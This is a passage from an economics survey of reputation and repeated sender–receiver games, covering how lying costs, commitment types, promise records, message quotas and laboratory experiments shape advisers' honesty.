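His payoff approaches 2/3, which is what he would earn with a binding rule. The punishment stops the highest-cost seller from earning more than 1/3 by copying him. If that seller's cost is close to 1, he gains almost nothing from a successful lie. He would earn barely more than 1/3 from the best binding rule even if buyers always trusted him, so very little punishment is needed. The same holds for every other type, so all of them can come close to their commitment payoffs in the same equilibrium.

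Uncertainty about how much the seller dislikes lying is a better answer to the objection about strange types than the health agency could give. Buyers only need to think it possible that the seller finds lying almost as unpleasant as losing a sale. They don't have to imagine someone who lies at a fixed rate regardless of his interest.

No type in these equilibria behaves like the fixed-rule type. Suppose the reluctant seller randomized between lying and honesty on every bad item in every period. He would have to be indifferent between the two each time, so recommending every item forever would also earn him his equilibrium payoff of about 1/3. A shameless seller who recommended every item would avoid the lying cost of 1/2 on the two-thirds of items that are bad, and so would earn about 2/3. But he cannot earn more than 8/15, so the reluctant seller cannot randomize every time. A similar argument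 rules out constant randomizing by the shameless seller, so each seller's behavior must depend on what has happened before.

### Sellers too ethical to lie

Pei also allows for ethical types, whose cost of lying is above 1. They would rather lose a sale than make it by lying, and the best rule they could commit to is complete honesty, which earns them 1/3.

If the seller can send a separate message that costs nothing, ethical types need not affect the others. In one equilibrium, he begins by saying whether he is ethical. If he says yes, he gives honest advice from then on and buyers follow it. If he says no, play continues as it would without ethical types. An ethical seller has no reason to say no, since he earns the most he can by saying yes. Among the other types, the one with the highest cost earns 1/3 either way, and the rest earn more by saying no.

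The result is different if the seller can only recommend items. Suppose his cost of lying is either 0 or 1.5. A shameless seller can now earn close to the full 2/3, more than when the other possible cost was 1/2. But this requires the ethical seller to lie about roughly half his bad items too, so that lying doesn't reveal that a seller is shameless. The ethical seller then earns about (2 − 1.5)/3, or 1/6, half of what he would earn if he were honest and buyers trusted him.

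To get him to lie, the equilibrium must reward him for lies and penalize him for admitting that items are bad. Pei shows that the shameless seller cannot earn his commitment payoff otherwise. Buyers seem unlikely to coordinate on such a pattern, so the 2/3 is less convincing here than the figures for types who are all tempted to lie.

Now suppose buyers also think the seller's cost might be 5. Someone with so high a cost can always get at least 0 by telling the truth, even if buyers ignore him, so he won't lie often. The seller with a cost of 1.5 could copy him. He would suffer less from each lie and earn at least

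(1/3) × (5 − 1.5) / (1 + 5) = 0.194.

This is more than the 1/6 he gets for providing cover, so he will no longer lie as often as the shameless seller needs. Adding a more honest type therefore hurts the shameless seller, whose payoff is now below 2/3 in every equilibrium, by an amount that doesn't vanish as he becomes more patient.

Pei calls this an outside option effect. In general, sellers who are not ethical can approach their commitment payoffs if and only if

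highest cost × (lowest ethical cost − 1) ≤ 2.

In the example, the highest cost can therefore be at most 4. If there is only one ethical type, its cost can be at most 2, because a seller with a higher cost would do better to be honest and ignored than to recommend half his bad items to trusting buyers.

### The best case is not a guarantee

Pei's figures are the highest payoffs possible in any equilibrium, whereas Fudenberg and Levine's guarantee holds in every equilibrium. A seller with a private lying cost might earn 8/15, but Pei's result does not ensure that the seller and his buyers will play the equilibrium that gives him this payoff.

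The result also covers only games with two states, two actions and a full, accurate record. Pei's upper limits apply to more games, but showing that players can reach them requires constructing an equilibrium in each case, which is intractable in general. Pei therefore presents the main result as "a proof of concept rather than a general lesson." Even a small dislike of lying can matter for a different reason when buyers never learn the quality of past items.

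### A reputation for keeping promises

In *A Reputation for Honesty*, Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022) obtain a guarantee for promises rather than advice. Their long-run player announces what it intends to do next. It may be an honest type, which chooses its announcements freely but keeps its word if it can, or an opportunistic type, which can announce one thing and do another. Each customer hears the current announcement and sees whether the player kept its past promises, but not what those promises or its past actions were.

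In their example, a firm can supply high or low quality. A customer gains 2 from buying high quality, loses 3 from buying low quality and gets 0 by staying away. High quality is cheap to produce in half of all periods and expensive in the other half, and only the firm knows which kind of period it is.

| Firm's payoff | Customer buys | Customer stays away |
|---|---|---|
| High quality, cheap period | 1 | −1 |
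| High quality, expensive period | −1 | −3 |
| Low quality, any period | 2 | 0 |

A firm that always supplied high quality and had its customers' trust would earn 0 on average. With a reputation for honesty, it could earn 1/2 by promising high quality when production was cheap and announcing low quality when it was expensive.

But an honest type is not enough to secure this payoff. *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, describes an equilibrium in which both types always announce low quality and supply it, and customers always stay away. If a firm did promise high quality, customers would think it was opportunistic and about to break its word. The honest firm could keep such a promise, but it would lose 1 even in a cheap period. Keeping the promise would not improve its reputation, because customers expect both types to keep their promises.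 The honest firm therefore never promises high quality, and customers never learn that they are wrong about which type would.

Morris's adviser has a similar problem, since even a true statement can damage her credibility. Here, the announcement stays suspect because the honest firm avoids making it.

A little uncertainty about what the firm can do removes this equilibrium. Suppose the firm can supply only high quality in 1% of periods, perhaps because an inspection makes low quality too risky, and only low quality in another 1%, perhaps because a skilled worker is ill. Customers don't know when this happens. An honest firm that can supply only high quality has to announce high quality, so customers who hear that announcement can no longer rule out that the firm is honest.

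If she still distrusts the promise, she must think there is a substantial chance that an opportunistic firm is making it and will break it. Keeping the promise then raises the firm's reputation by at least a certain amount. As with the chain store's fights, this can happen only a limited number of times. If the firm always knows what it can supply before it makes an announcement, either type earns nearly 0.49 in every equilibrium when it is patient enough. (The missing 0.01 comes from periods when the firm can't supply the quality it would have chosen.)

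Firms sometimes make promises they later can't keep. Fudenberg and colleagues mention Lincoln Electric, which promised in 1992 to share its domestic profits with its workers, only for losses in foreign operations to unexpectedly wipe out the surplus. A firm's reputation can then fall on average even if it keeps its word whenever possible, because the promises that suit it best may also be the ones most likely to become infeasible. The guarantee survives if the firm nearly always knows what it can do. Periods of distrust may still recur, but they make up only a small share of all periods. The guarantee can also survive when customers have noisy information about whether the firm kept its word.

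More detailed records can weaken the guarantee. If customers see every past promise and action, an opportunistic firm must consider whether an honest firm would have made the same promises. In one example where the two types have different preferences, an opportunistic firm that could earn nearly 2 with commitment earns only 1.75 in some equilibria. A record that shows only whether the firm kept its word avoids this problem, because the firm can match an honest firm's record while making whatever promises it prefers.

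The guarantee is also closer to the online seller's payoff from honesty, 1/3, than to his commitment payoff of 2/3. It covers the best the firm could do by committing to an action in each situation, without randomizing. It holds only if a customer who knows what the firm will do also knows whether she wants to buy. Suppose instead that customers need high quality in some periods and low quality in others, and only the firm knows which. Both types might then always promise low quality when they can, and supply it. Customers would trust the firm to keep its word, but they wouldn't buy because its promises wouldn't tell them whether the product suited them.

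The 2020 version also considers a firm that, like the online seller, reports quality, but influences it through effort. An honest firm chooses its effort freely and reports the resulting quality truthfully. If any quality can follow from any effort, a patient firm again secures its commitment payoff in every equilibrium. If quality reveals effort exactly, the bad equilibrium returns. An honest firm that makes no effort never has high quality to report, so customers can treat any report of high quality as a lie.

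## When receivers see past messages but never learn the truth

The online seller and the health agency were accountable for their advice because everyone later learned the truth, but often nobody does. An investor who turned down a deal may never find out how it would have gone, and a patient who recovers may not know whether the treatment was necessary. Later receivers then see only the adviser's past messages.

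Suppose buyers can see how often the seller has recommended his items but never learn whether any item was good. His best binding rule recommends two items in three, which leaves the same record as other rules whose recommendations no buyer would want to follow. The table compares three sellers. Each has 900 items, of which 300 are good, and recommends 600.

| What the seller recommends | Good items recommended | Bad items recommended | Chance that a recommended item is good |
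|---|---|---|---|
| Every good item and half the bad ones | 300 | 300 | 1/2 |
| Two-thirds of all items, at random | 200 | 400 | 1/3 |
| Every bad item and no good ones | 0 | 600 | 0 |

Doubt about the seller's type does not solve this problem by itself. Suppose buyers think there is a 1% chance that the seller is a commitment type who recommends every good item and 49% of the bad ones, which comes to 66% of all items. A strategic seller might recommend 66% of his items at random. Both types then say "buy" equally often, so nothing he says changes his 1% reputation. A buyer who hears "buy" thinks there is only a 33.5% chance that the item is good, so she ignores him. Since no message would persuade her, he has no reason to behave differently. This is an equilibrium in which he earns nothing, however patient he is.

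### How a record of messages can be enough

Luo and Wolitzky show that receivers can sometimes infer a player's rule from a record of past messages by considering his incentives. Two rules that leave the same record give him the same future payoffs, because later receivers cannot react to a difference they don't see. He will therefore use whichever rule earns him more today. If one rule earns strictly more today than every other rule with the same record, receivers can conclude that he is using it.

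The main example is a country that wants to deter attacks. In each period, an opponent decides whether to attack, the country gets a private signal of whether an attack has occurred, and the country then decides whether to fight. Later opponents see when the country fought but not what it had detected. The country wants a reputation for fighting only when it detects an attack. A country that fought equally often at random would leave the same record but would not deter opponents, because attacking it would not make a fight more likely.

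Suppose the signal is right 90% of the time and the country has these payoffs.

| | No attack detected | Attack detected |
|---|---|---|
| It does not fight | 1 | 0.3 |
| It fights | 0.2 | 0 |

Fighting lowers the country's payoff by 0.8 when it has detected nothing and by 0.3 when it has detected an attack. If it fought when it had detected nothing, it could move that fight to a period when it had detected an attack, gain 0.5 and leave the record unchanged. Opponents who see the expected number of fights can therefore infer that the country fights when it detects attacks. Committing to this rule would give the country a payoff of 0.9. If opponents give any positive probability to a type committed to the rule, and consider no other commitment types, a patient enough country gets nearly 0.9 or more in every equilibrium.

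If the 0.2 is changed to 0.8, fighting when the country has detected nothing lowers its payoff by only 0.2, so it would rather fight then than during an attack. Opponents expect this and attack. If they are nearly certain that the country is strategic, its payoff is only about 0.37, although its payoff from committing to the rule is still 0.9.

Luo and Wolitzky call a strategy confound-defeating if it earns the player more than any other strategy that leaves the same record. To state this formally for a sender, let γ(s, m) be the share of periods in which the state is s and the message is m, and let u(s, m) be the sender's payoff, given how receivers respond. Consider the problem of choosing γ to maximize

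Σ γ(s, m) × u(s, m),

where the shares for each state must add up to that state's probability, and the shares for each message must add up to its frequency in the record. A strategy is confound-defeating if its own γ is the only solution, and if this is true for every receiver response that the record could not prove wrong. Mathematicians call this an optimal transport problem. It has the same form as deciding which factories should supply which shops when each factory's output and each shop's order are fixed.

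There is a simple test when states and messages each have an order, such as bad and good, or "don't buy" and "buy". Suppose that switching to a higher message is always worth more to the sender in a higher state:

u(high, "high") − u(high, "low") > u(low, "high") − u(low, "low").

Economists call this strict supermodularity. If the sender used a lower message in a higher state than in a lower one, he could raise his payoff by swapping the two messages, and the record would not change. Luo and Wolitzky prove that under strict supermodularity, a strategy is confound-defeating exactly when it is monotone, meaning that the sender never uses a lower message in a higher state. A monotone strategy can still randomize, as long as any two states share at most one message.

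### A small cost of lying

The seller's best binding rule is monotone, because he says "buy" about every good item and uses both messages only for bad ones. But the theorem does not apply to him, because a sale earns him 1 whatever the item's quality. He earns the same from all rules with the same record, so none is uniquely best. Pure cheap talk always fails the test, because a message doesn't affect the sender's payoff when receivers ignore it.

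Now suppose the seller loses 0.01 whenever he recommends a bad item. If he recommends 600 of 900 items, at least 300 of his recommendations must be lies, because only 300 items are good. He reaches this minimum only by recommending every good item. He then loses 3 in total, compared with 4 if he recommends at random and 6 if he recommends only bad items. Buyers who know that he dislikes lying can infer that his 600 recommendations include all the good items.

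The equilibrium with random recommendations therefore disappears. A seller who recommends a random 66% of his items could tell fewer lies by recommending just as often but including every good item. The size of the lying cost doesn't matter, because his future payoff is the same either way.

The seller's cost of lying must apply even to lies that nobody believes. The record could not prove buyers wrong to ignore him, so his rule must be the best one against that response too. If he minded only lies that harmed a buyer, as in one of Pei's variants, all rules with the same record would give him the same payoff when buyers ignored him, and the theorem would not apply.

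With the cost in place, suppose buyers again give a 1% chance to the type that recommends every good item and 49% of the bad ones. If the strategic seller imitates this type forever, buyers must eventually predict his messages well. The expected number of periods in which their forecast is wrong by more than 10 percentage points is less than

−2 × ln(0.01) / 0.1² = 921.

Buyers also learn to rule out commitment types that recommend a different share of items. That leaves the type that follows the rule and a strategic seller who recommends about 66% of his items. Because lying is costly, such a strategic seller must be using nearly the same rule. Buyers therefore follow the seller's advice in either case, and a patient enough strategic seller earns about 0.66 in every equilibrium, minus the small cost of his lies.

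The chain store had to fight at most six entrants when they had the same initial doubt. The limit of 921 periods is loose, but it suggests that the seller may need far more patience than the chain store.

It is less clear where the cost would come from. Luo and Wolitzky describe it as a "grain of commitment power", which the sender takes on publicly at the start. But a seller can be fined for recommending bad items only if someone finds out which items were bad. If nobody ever does, the cost has to come from the seller's own conscience, and buyers have to be sure that he has one. The theorem allows only one strategic type, but Luo and Wolitzky say it extends to several if they all have the same best rule and that rule is confound-defeating for each of them. A seller who didn't mind lying at all would not meet this condition.

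### What buyers must believe about other types

The theorem also requires that no other commitment type leaves the same record as the one the seller imitates. Luo and Wolitzky consider this fairly innocuous for advice, because two arbitrary rules will rarely produce exactly the same message frequencies. But buyers who can imagine a seller who honestly recommends a third of his items might also imagine one who recommends a third at random, and both would leave the same record.

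The theorem then gives a weaker guarantee, which depends on how likely buyers think each type is. Consider only the commitment types that leave a given record. Let w be the weight buyers initially give to the useful type among them, and let c be the weight at which they would be indifferent about following the advice. Luo and Wolitzky define the useful type's salience as

(w − c) / (1 − c),

or 0 if this is negative. A very patient seller is sure of his payoff from the rule multiplied by its salience, plus what he would earn if buyers ignored him multiplied by the rest.

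The table applies this to the seller, leaving out the small cost of lying. In each row, the only other type with the same record recommends at random.

| Share of bad items the useful type recommends | Share of all items it recommends | Guarantee if no other type leaves this record | Weight at which buyers are indifferent | Guarantee if the useful type has 75% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
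| None | 33% | 0.33 | 25% | 0.22 |
| 25% | 50% | 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 49% | 66% | 0.66 | 97% | 0 |

The seller's most profitable rule leaves buyers barely willing to follow his recommendations, so they ignore him if there is even a small chance that he recommends at random. If buyers think he might be completely honest and rule out that he recommends at random, he can still earn about 1/3 without anyone ever checking an item.

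The seller's payoff also has an upper limit. If buyers are nearly certain that he is strategic, he cannot earn noticeably more in any equilibrium than he would by committing to the best monotone rule. For this seller, that rule is also the best overall, so the limit is about 2/3. If buyers also allow for the 49% type, and no other type produces the same record of messages, the upper and lower limits nearly meet. The theory then predicts his payoff almost exactly, which is rare in repeated games.

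The theorem also suggests how the mechanic could avoid losing his customers. An honest mechanic prefers to match the repair to the problem, so his payoff is supermodular without any cost of lying. Luo and Wolitzky point out that he can keep adding to his record if there is always a small chance that a motorist has to hire him. If motorists also think he might be committed to making the right repair, and no other commitment type leaves the same record, a patient mechanic can secure his commitment payoff.

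### Persuasion rules left out

Some of the best persuasion rules are not monotone in any order. In one of Luo and Wolitzky's examples, the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the receiver chooses the expected value of the state. The sender earns 1 if the receiver chooses 1/3 or 2/3, and 0 otherwise. With commitment, he can earn 1 every time by saying "high" two-thirds of the time when the state is 1 and one-third of the time when it is 0, and "low" otherwise.

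The sender uses both messages in both states, so if he even slightly disliked misreporting, he would want to rearrange them. He could say "high" exactly when the state is 1, which would still be half the time. Receivers who expected this would choose 0 or 1, and he would earn nothing. A monotone rule can produce only one of the two choices he wants. The best such rule is to say "high" whenever the state is 1 and half the time when it is 0. The receiver then chooses 2/3 after "high", and the sender earns 3/4 on average.

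Luo and Wolitzky give a general test that places the states on one line and the messages on another, then connects each state to every message the rule uses in it. The rule passes if the points can be arranged so that no connections cross. Every rule that sends a single message in each state passes, but this is of limited help because, as Kamenica and Lin showed, commitment usually helps only when the best rule randomizes. Rules that randomize only at the border between neighboring groups of states also pass, including the seller's rule.

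### Limiting how often each message counts

Receivers may be able to discipline a sender without believing in commitment types, by putting a quota on each message. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, consider what a quota can achieve if the sender has to respect it. He can then depart from his announced rule only in ways that leave the overall frequency of each message unchanged. Lin and Liu have in mind organizations such as universities, which publish how many students received each grade but not how they assigned them.

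In one example, 30 of a dealer's 100 cars are good, and buyers want a car only if it is at least 50% likely to be good. The dealer earns 2 from any sale, while an unsold good car is worth 1 to him and an unsold bad car is worth nothing. The best rule he could commit to passes all the good cars and 30 of the bad ones, which earns him 120. If buyers trusted his grades, he could instead fail every good car and pass 60 bad ones. He would still sell 60 cars but keep the good ones, for a total of 150. Lin and Liu show that he could gain from a similar swap under any rule that sells cars, so he sells none.

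A school with 30 able students out of 100 faces similar odds but has different preferences. It earns 2 for placing an able student and 1 for placing a weaker one. The same rule earns it 90, and it would earn less if it passed weaker students in place of able ones. The school can therefore do as well as it could with full commitment.

A rule is credible in this sense if the sender cannot gain by exchanging messages between states, either in pairs or in longer cycles. A sender who cares only about the receiver's action never gains from such an exchange, because the receiver takes each action as often as before. The online seller could therefore earn his full 2/3 if he had to recommend two-thirds of his items.

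*Dynamic Sender-Receiver Games* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2012) shows how a receiver can enforce a quota herself. In a version of the paper's example, a client chooses left or right each period, and each is equally likely to be correct. She earns 1 on average if she always goes right and 1.5 if she always chooses correctly. Her adviser knows which choice is correct but always prefers her to go right. He gets 2 when she goes right, 1.5 when she goes left and left is correct, and 1 when she goes left and it isn't. In a single meeting, she ignores him and goes right.

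Now suppose they meet repeatedly. She follows his advice in odd-numbered periods, and in even-numbered periods she does the opposite of what she did in the previous period. If he falsely says "right", he gains 0.5 today, but she goes left instead of right in the next period, which lowers his payoff by 0.75 on average. He therefore tells the truth if his discount factor is above 2/3.

This arrangement wastes every second period, but longer blocks waste much less. The client can follow his advice until she has chosen one action in half of a block's periods, and then choose the other action until the block ends. If the blocks are long and both players are patient, she nearly always has useful advice, and he does best by telling the truth most of the time. Her payoff approaches 1.5 and his approaches 1.75, less than the 2 he would get if she ignored him.

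Renault and colleagues compare this with Jackson and Sonnenschein's (2007) mechanism, in which each person makes many reports and those reports must match prescribed frequencies. Margaria and Smolin (2018) used a different approach to study long-run advice from senders who care only about the receiver's action.

The client has a reason to keep to the quota because the adviser sees her actions. If she always went right, he would stop giving her useful advice and her payoff would fall from about 1.5 to 1.

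### Quotas when the sender sees nothing

Jain removes this threat by assuming that the sender never learns what the receiver did, as when a doctor cannot tell whether patients take their medicine. Jain shows that a very patient sender who cares only about the receiver's action can still reach his commitment payoff.

To apply this to the seller, suppose that he never learns which of his recommendations led to a sale and that the same buyer returns every period. She divides time into blocks of 300 items and follows at most 200 "buy" messages and 100 "don't buy" messages in each. After reaching either limit, she treats any further messages of that kind as the other kind. The seller makes exactly 200 sales per block whatever he says, so he cannot gain by departing from his best rule.

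If he follows that rule, he will say "buy" about 200 times, though the number will often be off by eight or so by chance. When he says "buy" too often, the buyer turns down some items that are equally likely to be good or bad, so she loses nothing on average. When he says it too rarely, she has to buy some items that he has told her are bad. On average, this happens to about 3 items in a block of 300 and about 33 in a block of 30,000. Her average loss per item therefore shrinks toward zero as the blocks get longer.

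If the sender's payoff also depends on the state, quotas achieve less. Jain proves that when states are independent across periods, the possible long-run payoffs are exactly those that quotas like Lin and Liu's allow, along with averages of them. Lin and Liu's car dealer would still sell nothing. When today's state helps predict tomorrow's, receivers can also check which messages follow each other, which sometimes makes better outcomes possible.

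A seller with a quota earns the same however he fills it, so he has no reason to lie, but also no reason to be truthful. Barton (2026), in *Purification and Perturbations of Communication and Repeated Games*, proves that players whose preferences are even slightly private will not base their behavior on private information that has no effect on their own payoffs. For a seller who cares only about sales, an item's quality is such information, so advice that relies on his indifference is fragile. If he slightly disliked lying, he would fill the quota with good items first, but if he slightly preferred to keep good items for himself, he would fill it with bad ones, as the car dealer would.

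### Would buyers enforce the quota?

Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos (2022), in *Goodwill in communication*, also study long-run advice when the quality of the advice and the receiver's response both stay private. They conclude that without feedback the relationship "can never restore commitment." In their model, repeated advice is equivalent to a single conversation in which the expert can also destroy a limited amount of his own payoff. This option often helps, but according to Jain it doesn't help a sender who cares only about the receiver's action.

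To see why, let V be the seller's highest average payoff in any equilibrium of the kind Kuvalekar and colleagues consider. At least one of his messages must leave the buyer thinking the item is probably bad, so she doesn't buy. That message earns him nothing today and cannot lead to more than V from the next period on, so it is worth at most δV. Quality doesn't affect his payoff, so every message he uses must be worth the same to him. V is therefore at most δV, which is possible only if V is zero.

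The table compares the most that the seller and the think tank from Lipnowski and Ravid's example can earn.

| | Single meeting | Repeated advice without feedback, Kuvalekar and colleagues | Repeated advice without feedback, Jain | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Think tank | 1 | 1 | 5/3 | 5/3 |

The results differ because the two papers define equilibrium differently. Kuvalekar and colleagues use perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which every player must do what is best after every possible history. Jain uses uniform equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a tiny amount on average by changing their behavior, and the same plan must work for all sufficiently patient players.

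The difference between perfect Bayesian and uniform equilibrium matters when the quota runs out. The seller has said "don't buy", the buyer knows the item is bad, and the quota requires her to buy it anyway. He will never find out what she did, so buying it has no effect on his later advice. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium she refuses. But if she always refuses, he gains by saying "buy" more often, and the quota no longer restrains him. In a uniform equilibrium she can buy the item because such cases are rare enough to barely lower her average payoff. Jain defends this as a natural way for receivers to hold a sender to account for the overall pattern of his messages.

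This defense is more convincing for an organization that receives thousands of reports than for an individual buyer. The organization could apply a quota automatically and accept a few bad decisions. An individual would have to make purchases she knew were mistakes, even though nobody would notice if she didn't. If there were a new buyer each period, the few who had to buy a bad item would have no other purchases to offset the loss, so they would have no reason to accept it.

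Luo and Wolitzky's receivers never have to act against their own interest in equilibrium, so their result does not depend on this tolerance. It depends on both commitment types and the cost of lying. If lies cost the seller 0.01 but buyers were sure that he was strategic, he could be at most 0.01 better off today with a good item than with a bad one. The argument above would then limit his average payoff to about 0.003. With commitment types, an honest "don't buy" can improve his reputation, as it did for the health agency, and so give him a higher future payoff than he could have expected before saying it.

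## What people do in experiments and in financial markets

Experimenters can set the payoffs in a reputation game and the amount of doubt about a player's type, then compare what subjects do with the equilibrium. Market data come from professionals whose careers depend on their advice, but researchers can't observe what those professionals knew or wanted.

### Borrowers who repay until the end

Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, began this line of experiments with a lending game. One borrower meets eight lenders in turn. Each lender decides whether to make a loan, and a borrower who gets one either repays or defaults. Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, explains that the game has the same structure as the chain store game. An ordinary borrower would rather default than repay, but would rather repay than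 get no loan. If lenders were sure they faced an ordinary borrower, backward induction would rule out every loan.

The experimenters therefore gave a small, controlled share of borrowers payoffs that made repaying the better choice. An ordinary borrower should then repay the early loans to pass for a reliable one, and default more often as the end approaches.

After many repetitions of the eight-loan game, subjects behaved roughly like this, but borrowers repaid more often than predicted and kept repaying for longer. Camerer and Weigelt suggested that lenders had a "homemade" prior, a belief they brought into the laboratory themselves. The borrowers' behavior would be rational if lenders thought there was a 17% chance, on top of the share set by the experimenters, that a borrower preferred to repay.

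They estimated the 17% from the same behavior it was meant to explain, so it needed an independent test. Ochs and Neral (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, ran a version of the game with the original payoffs and got similar results. When they changed the borrowers' payoffs, behavior changed systematically, but in the opposite direction from what the theory predicts. A homemade prior cannot explain that, and the prior they estimated from their own data didn't match the 17% either. Schmidt fitted several modified versions of the theory to data from earlier experiments. Some fitted quite well, but the size of the modification varied across designs.

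These experiments support the general pattern of good behavior early and exploitation late, but they give much less support to the exact calculation that is supposed to produce it.

### Honest until it matters

The false friend in Sobel's model tells the truth until the stakes are high enough to make a lie worthwhile. *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2020) tested this with 417 subjects in Paris, mostly undergraduates. In each of 20 periods, a sender reports whether the state is 0 or 1, and a receiver picks a number between 0 and 1, with squared losses as in the friend-and-enemy example. The receiver learns the true state after each period. Period 5 counts five times as much as any other. One sender in five is a computer that always tells the truth, and the rest are people who gain whatever the receiver loses.

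In equilibrium, human senders tell their first lie in one of the first five periods, and only 14% wait until period 5. If more waited, receivers would be suspicious in period 5 and waiting would no longer be worthwhile. In the experiment, 28% waited. They earned an average of 361 points over the first five periods, compared with 292 for those who lied sooner. In equilibrium, the two groups would have earned the same.

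Receivers partly followed Bayes' rule. They trusted the sender a little more each period as long as they had seen only true reports. Once they had seen a lie, they mostly ignored the sender and chose numbers close to 1/2.

Receivers' mistake was to trust the report too much in period 5. Of every 100 senders, 20 were computers and about 22 were people who told the truth four times and then lied. After four true reports, the fifth was therefore about as likely to be false as true, and a receiver should have chosen a number near 1/2. On average, receivers chose a number only about 0.29 away from the report, much as they had in period 4. Among those who had seen four true reports, 24% grew more trusting until period 4 and became more cautious in period 5. Another 57% never became more cautious, and they earned about 12% less over the five periods.

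Ettinger and Jehiel's explanation is that many receivers reason too coarsely. The experimenters had told them that human senders lie half the time overall. A receiver who takes this to mean half the time in every period will conclude, after four true reports, that the sender is 80% likely to be a computer, and will put the chance of a lie in period 5 at only 10%. A sender who understands this will wait to lie. Ettinger and Jehiel assume that a quarter of subjects think strategically, that the rest think coarsely, and that coarse senders lie at random.

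The table shows the share of human senders who told the truth four times and then lied.

| Sessions | Standard equilibrium | Model with coarse reasoning | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 14% | 27% | 28% |
| One sender in ten is a computer | 7.5% | 27% | 25% |
| Period 5 counts ten times as much | 18% | 27% | 19% |
| Receivers know the senders' payoffs | 14% | 27% | 19% |
| The game ends after period 5 | 14% | 27% | 5% |

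Ettinger and Jehiel chose the one-quarter share to fit the first row, so the match there is not evidence for the coarse model. The second row is better evidence, and so is the finding that about a quarter of receivers were cautious at the right moment. In the third row, the standard theory's prediction is close to the observed share, but the theory predicts a rise from the baseline and the share fell.

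Neither model explains the last row. In the 20-period games, each human sender had to send 9, 10 or 11 false reports and make the rest true. A sender who has to tell the truth about ten times anyway may as well use some of those true reports before period 5. The shorter sessions dropped both this requirement and the last 15 periods, so it is unclear which change made the tactic nearly disappear. Some of the patient trust-building in the baseline may therefore come from the experiment's design.

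Receivers learned from being deceived. In the last two of their five games, 30% of receivers who had already met this tactic became cautious in period 5, compared with 3% of those who had not. When receivers knew the senders' payoffs, the tactic was profitable in the first two games but not in the last three. Such learning may not protect people much outside the laboratory, where, as Ettinger and Jehiel point out, inexperienced people keep replacing experienced ones.

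### Pairs who could have agreed to be honest

In theory, the threat of being ignored can keep a sender honest even if everyone knows what he wants. Wilson and Vespa (2020), in *Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future*, tested whether pairs of participants would find such an equilibrium. In their game, a project is good or bad with equal probability. The sender knows which it is and says "Invest" or "Don't", and the receiver then invests fully, partially or not at all. The payoffs can be scaled as follows.

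| Receiver's choice | Sender's payoff | Receiver's payoff, good project | Receiver's payoff, bad project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full investment | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Partial investment | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| No investment | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A receiver who ignores the sender does best with partial investment, which gives the sender 1/3. If the sender is always honest and the receiver makes the best use of the advice, the sender gets 1 from a good project and 0 from a bad one, or 1/2 on average. The discount factor is 3/4, so the immediate gain from lying about a bad project raises the sender's average payoff by 1/4. Being ignored from then on lowers it by only 3/4 × (1/2 − 1/3), or 1/8, so the sender lies.

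The sender does better by being honest if the receiver invests partially even when the sender says "Don't". By lying, the sender then gains (1/4) × (2/3), or 1/6, but loses 3/4 × (2/3 − 1/3), or 1/4. Wilson and Vespa call the extra 1/3 an information rent. The receiver provides it by passing up the best response to a bad project, but still earns 5/6 on average instead of 2/3. Kivinen and Kuzmics's regular customer makes a similar sacrifice, since she has to buy some items she knows are bad.

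Wilson and Vespa's *Online Appendix to Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future* (2019) gives the detailed results. Each subject played 15 such relationships, in sessions of 14 or 16 people. The table covers all rounds of the last eight relationships.

| | Same partner throughout | Receiver also sees what the sender would have said in the other state | Transfers allowed | Partners can chat |
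|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender admits that a project is bad | 26% | 32% | 57% | 80% |
| Receiver invests fully after "Invest" | 25% | 30% | 47% | 83% |
| Receiver invests partially after "Don't" | 39% | 38% | 12% | 73% |
| Full investment when the project is good | 28% | 35% | 52% | 86% |

Without chat or transfers, most pairs ended up close to babbling. Having a lasting partner made little difference. Across all 15 relationships, senders with a bad project said "Invest" about 68% of the time when they had a lasting partner and 79% when they changed partners every round, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

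Full investment is the best choice only if the project is at least 2/3 likely to be good. When a lasting partner sent "Invest", the project was good 57% of the time. Most receivers invested partially, which was the right response to senders who lied that often.

With a lasting partner, senders who admitted that the first project was bad earned about a quarter as much in that round as those who lied. They earned more than the liars in later rounds, so the two groups' totals were almost equal. A sender who tried honesty therefore had little reason to think it worked better than lying.

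One possible obstacle is that an honest sender and a liar both say "Invest" when the project is good, so a receiver can't tell them apart until a bad project comes along. In the second column of the table, the receiver learns after every round what the sender would have said in the other state, which removes this obstacle but barely helped.

Talking to each other helped far more. Wilson and Vespa had two people code the chats, and 77% of the conversations mentioned the arrangement with the information rent, while only 7% mentioned full honesty without it. Pairs who mentioned the rent were about 50 percentage points more likely to invest fully in every good project. That comparison is less reliable than the one between treatments, because pairs chose what to talk about and those who thought of the arrangement may already have been more capable. Hardly any pairs discussed punishment. Most of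 those who mentioned the rent didn't say what would happen if someone broke the agreement, although the theory relies entirely on that threat.

### Advisers who hold back

Advisers were more restrained in Cooper, Hamman and Weber's *Fool Me Once* (2020), an experiment with 690 subjects at Florida State University. An adviser makes recommendations to the same five investors for 20 periods. In each period, an investor can keep 7 or invest. Investing pays the number of people who invest plus the quality of the project, a whole number from 0 to 5. If everyone invests, investors lose at a quality of 0 or 1, break even at 2 and gain above that. The adviser earns 10 if all five invest and 2 otherwise, except at a quality of 0, when they earn 10 only if nobody invests.

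The conflict is therefore greatest when quality is 1. The adviser sees a signal of quality that is right 80% of the time, and in a single meeting would recommend investing whenever the signal was at least 1. In a longer relationship, investors can discipline the adviser by staying away for two periods after a recommended project turns out badly. They have to do this even if they think the adviser was honest and the signal was wrong, just as buyers have to punish the online seller for mistaken reviews.

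Of 84 advisers, 14% recommended investing at every signal of 1 or more, 29% waited for at least a 2, and 24% were more cautious still. The remaining third followed no consistent rule. Investors punished bad advice. If a recommended project had a quality of 0 or 1, about 0.7 fewer of the five investors followed each of the adviser's next two recommendations to invest. The effect had faded by the third.

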